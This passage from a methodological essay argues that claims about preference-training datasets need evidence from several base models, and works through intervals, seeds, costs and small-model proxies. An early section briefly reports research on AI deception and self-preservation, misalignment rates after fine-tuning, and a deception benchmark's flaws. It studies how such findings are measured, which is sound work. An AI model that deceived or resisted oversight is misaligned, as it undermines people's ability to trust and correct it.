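Two position papers from 2026 call for standards that go beyond disclosure. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) discuss studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They distinguish three kinds of claim:

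- a behavioural claim states how often a model does something under particular conditions;
- a functional claim states that the behaviour has an effect that matters for safety;
- a causal claim states why the behaviour happens, and requires an intervention and tests of other explanations.

"Our dataset made the model safer" is a causal claim, but a table of scores from different models is only behavioural evidence. When the evidence doesn't support a claim, Gupta and colleagues want authors to make a weaker one. For example, dataset B's creators could still say that their finished model scored 66.

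Their experiments show how easily a misalignment rate can have other explanations. When they rescored the same responses with different judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were judged misaligned. A study that found a similar rate after training on harmful data would need this kind of control to attribute that rate to the data's harmfulness.

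Gupta and colleagues' checklist requires authors to list two to five other explanations for a result, test them, and report which remain plausible. This would suit the imagined paper well if its authors thought of the base model as a possible explanation. The checklist's examples, such as role-play, confusion and loss of ability, do not include it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. By that standard, a dataset meant to stop a model from helping with weapons needs better evidence than one meant to make its answers friendlier.

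In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise the habit of studying and patching finished models. They want researchers to study how behaviour develops from pretraining onward, so that developers can predict problems, correct them during training and eventually design training that avoids them.

One of their examples is directly relevant to how much credit data deserves. Researchers can ask what would happen if they reshuffled all the training data and retrained the model, or how much each example contributed to one particular finished model. The answers can differ because data that comes later in training has more influence. Preference data usually comes near the end, so some of the credit it receives may be due to its position.

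Biderman and colleagues also discuss the "Bender Rule", named after the linguist Emily Bender, which is that researchers should name the languages they study. Under an equivalent rule for preference data, authors would write "improved Llama 3.1 8B" instead of "improves alignment".

### Cost, confidentiality and box-ticking

Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, so cost is a serious objection to studying it, but the objection is weaker for preference training. At the earlier estimate of \$160 per run, training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoint with five seeds on each of two datasets would cost about \$1,600. The same ten runs at 70 billion parameters would cost about \$24,000, which is a lot for a university group. Some disclosures are free, such as the number of settings tried.

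Confidentiality is sometimes a good reason to withhold data. In Coakley and colleagues' audit, about 9% of the experimental papers from 2024 relied on closed datasets. Coakley and colleagues accept that privacy makes some of this unavoidable, but they want researchers to share data by default and explain when they can't. Developers who release their models often withhold data too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe. But a company can usually name its starting checkpoint and report that checkpoint's score without revealing any preference data.

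Box-ticking is harder to fix, because authors can meet a requirement without producing good evidence. DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, but Gupta and colleagues audited it and found that 18% of the scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge the answers. Adding questions to a checklist could produce more formulaic answers. Requests for specific numbers are harder to satisfy with an empty "Yes", and readers can sometimes check the numbers.

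Another objection is that demands for better evidence can delay action on serious risks, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that weak evidence can justify precautions as long as nobody presents it as settled. A developer could reasonably adopt a promising safety dataset after one good run, but should not claim from that run that the dataset is better in general.

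Authors could report most of the following in a line or two. NeurIPS does not ask for any of them by name, though several would count as experimental details.

| Missing disclosure | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint and earlier post-training of every model compared | Crediting the data with the effect of a stronger model |
| Each starting checkpoint's score on the same test with the same prompt | Mistaking a strong start for a large gain |
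| The number of settings the authors tried on each dataset | Crediting the data with extra tuning or a lucky run |
| The number of pairs, response tokens and training updates for each dataset | Mistaking the effect of more data for the effect of better data |
| Overlap between the test questions and the pretraining or preference data | Mistaking memorised answers for new ability |
| Average answer length, and whether the test's judge also labelled the training pairs | Mistaking the judge's taste for quality |
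| Results for every model the authors tried, including failures | Presenting an effect on one model as a general one |

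## What experiment would justify a claim about a dataset?

To justify a general claim about a dataset, a developer has to train several different models on it and on a rival dataset, with equal tuning for both. The number of models matters most. In Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, TuluDPO beat HelpSteer by 3.52 points on Llama and 2.54 on Qwen. Those two results alone can't rule out that HelpSteer is better on average for other models, but the results from all eight of their models can.

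### Designing the experiment

"TuluDPO is better than HelpSteer" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that DPO on TuluDPO gives a higher average score on a named set of benchmarks than DPO on HelpSteer does, for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that have had SFT but no preference training. This version specifies which models the claim covers, the training method and the measure.

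The developer then lists the public checkpoints that fit the description and picks some from different families and sizes, ideally at random. They train each checkpoint separately on every dataset.

Testing the effect of dataset size requires two comparisons, one using both datasets as released and the other using random samples of 10,681 TuluDPO pairs to match HelpSteer's 10,681 prompts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much size might matter. It found that performance after training grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. By that rule, TuluDPO's larger size would make its gain about 16% larger than HelpSteer's, but its average gain across the eight models was almost seven times as large (3.1 points against 0.46). This suggests that size isn't the whole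 explanation. However, the rule comes from experiments without human preferences or DPO, so it can't replace the matched comparison.

Each combination of model and dataset also needs the same tuning budget. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues pretrained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on the DCLM web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original was better at one learning rate and the stricter version at a slightly higher one, with three seeds for each. They argue that researchers should compare each dataset at its own best settings, because developers will tune the settings before any large run.

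The tests should be newer than the models, and their questions should not appear in either dataset. TruthfulQA would be a poor choice because it overlaps with UltraFeedback, and so with TuluDPO. If the claim is about the preferences themselves, shuffled labels and SFT on the chosen responses are useful controls.

Before training starts, the developer should write down the main score, the rule for handling failed runs and the method of calculating the interval. Otherwise the developer can too easily choose a favourable measure afterwards. For instance, a team could present Code-Preference-Pairs as the best dataset by citing its coding scores, or as one of the worst by citing its overall averages.

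### Why more seeds can't replace more models

Psychologists have known about a similar problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs, tests people on them, and gets significantly higher results for the nouns. Another picks different words and gets significantly higher results for the verbs. Both may be right about their own words, but neither has shown anything about nouns and verbs in general, and testing more people on the same words wouldn't help.

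In an experiment on datasets, the models correspond to the words and the seeds to the people. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which treats some influences on a score as random draws from a larger population. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) applies this method to machine learning.

The additive model from earlier needs only a small change. Let $S_{ijk}$ be the score of model $i$ after training on dataset $j$ with seed $k$:

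$$S_{ijk} = \mu + b_i + d_j + c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, $b_i$ the base-model effect, $d_j$ the dataset effect, $c_{ij}$ the interaction and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ the noise. The change is to treat $b_i$ and $c_{ij}$ as random, because another choice of models would have given other values. Subtracting the scores for datasets A and B on the same model removes $b_i$:

$$D_i = (d_A - d_B) + (c_{iA} - c_{iB}) + \text{noise}$$

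Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $c_{iA} - c_{iB}$, which measures how much the true difference between the datasets varies from model to model. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds. With $M$ models and $n$ seeds for each combination, the average difference has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

More seeds per model shrink only the second term. With a total of $R = 2Mn$ runs, the second term is $4\sigma^2/R$ no matter how the developer divides the runs between models and seeds. The first term depends only on the number of models, so the most precise estimate comes from using each pair of runs on a new model.

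For example, suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, which would roughly fit Djuhera and colleagues' results:

| Models | Seeds per combination | Total runs | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.57 |

Eight models with one seed each give a better estimate than two models with any number of seeds.

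Some repeated runs are still worthwhile because single runs can't separate interaction from noise. If $\sigma$ were 0.6 instead of 0.3 in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, $\tau$ would be only about 0.3, and most of the differences between models would be noise. The interval for the average doesn't require separating interaction from noise, since the spread of the $D_i$ already includes both. But a developer who wants to know whether models really respond differently needs repeated runs on at least a few of them.

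### From two models to eight

The average of 3.52 and 2.54 is 3.03, and their standard deviation is 0.69. A 95% interval for the average over the whole population is

$$\bar D \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. For two models, $t$ is 12.706, so the interval is $3.03 \pm 12.706 \times 0.49$, or about −3.2 to 9.3. The multiplier is so large because two results give a very unreliable estimate of the spread. Two models can easily give similar results by luck even when models in general vary a lot.

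| Models | Average difference | Standard deviation | $t$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen | 3.03 | 0.69 | 12.706 | −3.2 to 9.3 |
| Four, if the average and spread stayed the same | 3.03 | 0.69 | 3.182 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| Eight, if the average and spread stayed the same | 3.03 | 0.69 | 2.365 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| The actual eight | 2.64 | 0.91 | 2.365 | 1.9 to 3.4 |

Most of the interval's narrowing comes from going from two models to four. Differences across the eight models actually tested varied more than expected from the first two, from 1.65 points on Instella and SmolLM2 to 4.36 on SmolLM3, but the interval is still well above zero.

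Few people would believe that HelpSteer might be 3 points better, even after seeing only the first two results. A developer with two models could reasonably estimate the spread from an earlier experiment, which would narrow the interval a lot. But the spread depends on which datasets are compared. When Djuhera and colleagues compared UltraMix with TuluDPO, which supplied most of UltraMix's pairs, the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.5.

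The difference on a single new model is less certain than the average difference. Its prediction interval is $\bar D \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/M}$, which gives 0.3 to 4.9 points for the eight models, so TuluDPO would probably still win, but perhaps by very little. This interval assumes that the differences are normally distributed. Without that assumption, eight wins out of eight are compatible with HelpSteer being better on up to 31% of models, because TuluDPO would then still win on all eight randomly chosen models 5% of the time ($0.69^8 \approx 0.05$). Lowering the 31% limit to below 10% would take 29 wins out of 29.

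### Available models are not a random sample

These intervals wrongly assume that the models are independent random draws from the population. Djuhera and colleagues chose models with public SFT checkpoints or made the checkpoints themselves, and other models may respond differently.

Models also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they have the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. If the dataset effects of any two models in a sample have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

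$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of 0.1, eight models are worth 4.7, and with 0.3 they are worth 2.6. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.59, which made 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors on questions are not dataset effects, so that figure can't be carried over, but it shows how quickly the benefit of extra models can disappear.

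Djuhera and colleagues' eight models come from six developers, including two OLMo 2 models and two SmolLM models. Averaging each pair, so that each developer counts once, gives an interval of 1.9 to 3.3, almost the same as before. The two OLMo 2 models gave similar differences (2.49 and 2.64), but the two SmolLM models did not (4.36 and 1.65). Similarity between models from the same developer therefore doesn't seem to be a serious problem here. This check can't detect the effects of anything all eight models share, such as training software and benchmarks.

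The safest response is to limit the claim to the models tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mixed-effects analysis of six models but limits its findings to those six, because estimates for language models in general would need a much larger sample.

### Do cheap experiments predict expensive ones?

This experiment would take much less compute if small models ranked datasets in the same order as large ones. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining data in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets with three seeds each. (Chang and colleagues took their 75 base models from this collection.) For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better on a small model was also better on the billion-parameter models.

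Ranking with models of 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing, and needed only about 2% of the compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small model sizes did no better.

Prediction accuracy depended on the benchmark. Small models predicted results well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but were almost useless for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A benchmark worked well if its scores varied little between random seeds or a lot between datasets. For coding, measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers raised prediction accuracy from near chance to about 80%, since small models hardly ever solve a whole coding problem. This didn't help predict accuracy in mathematics.

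*DataDecide* used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size, which Wang and colleagues criticise. They tuned their larger models separately for each of 23 datasets and found that small models trained at ordinary learning rates predicted the resulting ranking of datasets with a correlation below 0.75. Using much lower learning rates for the small models raised the correlation above 0.92. They attribute this to two effects that a training step has on the validation loss. One depends on how well the training data matches the validation data, and the other depends on the curvature of the loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first effect but quadruples the second, so very small steps leave mostly the first, which is more consistent across model sizes.

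There is less evidence for SFT data. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the rankings of data subsets on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B had a correlation of 0.82. Results may transfer less well across model families than across sizes. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) selected examples using a Qwen model and found no advantage over its comparison method on Llama 3.2 3B until it recalculated the value of each example on Llama.

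There doesn't seem to be an equivalent study of preference datasets. In the closest study, Li compared preference-training methods and found that rankings on models with up to 3 billion parameters did not predict the ranking at 7 billion. Li suggests that the larger models could already reason well enough, so the methods differed mainly in how well they taught the answer format.

Djuhera and colleagues' scores allow a rough test of whether small models rank datasets the same way larger ones do. Their five datasets form ten pairs, and the order on the two smallest models, OLMo 2 1B and SmolLM2, matched the order on Llama or Qwen for eight to ten of them. (The range reflects the paper's conflicting results for ORPO and UltraFeedback.) The order on Llama matched the order on Qwen for nine pairs, so the small models' rankings predicted the larger models' rankings about as well as the larger models'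 rankings predicted each other. But four of the ten pairs include TuluDPO, which scored highest on every model, so this was an easy test. The result supports using small models to eliminate weak datasets, but not to choose between close ones.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Our finished model scores higher than theirs | Both models' scores on the same test, with enough questions |
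| Dataset A is better than B for this checkpoint | Both datasets on that checkpoint, with equal tuning and enough seeds |
| A has better pairs, not just more of them | The same comparison with equal-sized samples |
| A's labels (or prompts, or responses) are the reason | An ablation that changes only that part |
| A is better on average for a stated kind of model | At least four checkpoints from different families, and an interval across models that excludes zero |
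| A is better for almost any model of that kind | Far more checkpoints, with few or no reversals |
| A is better for much larger models too | At least one comparison at the larger size |

Four checkpoints is a judgement based on how quickly the interval narrows, and detecting a small difference would take more. The last row also gives a minimum, because testing one large model has the same weakness as testing one small model.

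### If the full experiment costs too much

A fully crossed experiment with eight models, five datasets and three seeds takes 120 final runs. Trying nine settings for each pair of model and dataset, each for 30% of a full run, adds the equivalent of 108 more. At the earlier estimate of \$160 for a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the total would be about \$36,500.

Most claims need only two datasets, the new one and its strongest rival. That allows much cheaper designs:

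| Design for two datasets | Final runs | Tuning, in full runs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, three seeds, nine settings | 48 | 43 | \$14,600 |
| Eight models, one seed (three seeds on two of the models), three settings | 24 | 14 | \$6,100 |
| Four models, one seed, three settings | 8 | 7 | \$2,400 |

If differences varied between models as much as they did for TuluDPO and HelpSteer, the design that needs the least compute could still establish an average difference of about 1.5 points. Using small models reduces compute further. Djuhera and colleagues report that training on TuluDPO took 3 GPU hours for OLMo 2 1B and 11 for Llama.

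A developer who has to compare all five datasets can train each model on only some of them. If each of ten models is trained separately on a different pair of datasets, every pair is compared on exactly one model, and the additive model combines the results. This takes 20 runs instead of 50 but doubles the standard error of each comparison. Training all ten models on just two datasets also takes 20 runs and would compare those two as precisely as the full 50, so it is usually better to drop datasets than models.

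### If only one model matters

A developer who wants to improve one particular model needs only the single-checkpoint comparison, not the interval across models, and can spend any remaining budget on seeds.

However, the developer usually has to decide which datasets to try by reading papers about other people's models. For a new model, the range of 0.3 to 4.9 points is then more relevant than the average, and a paper that tested only one model can't provide a range. When the developer changes its base model, it will also need to know whether its old choice of data still holds. Results from several models are the best guide short of running the comparison again.
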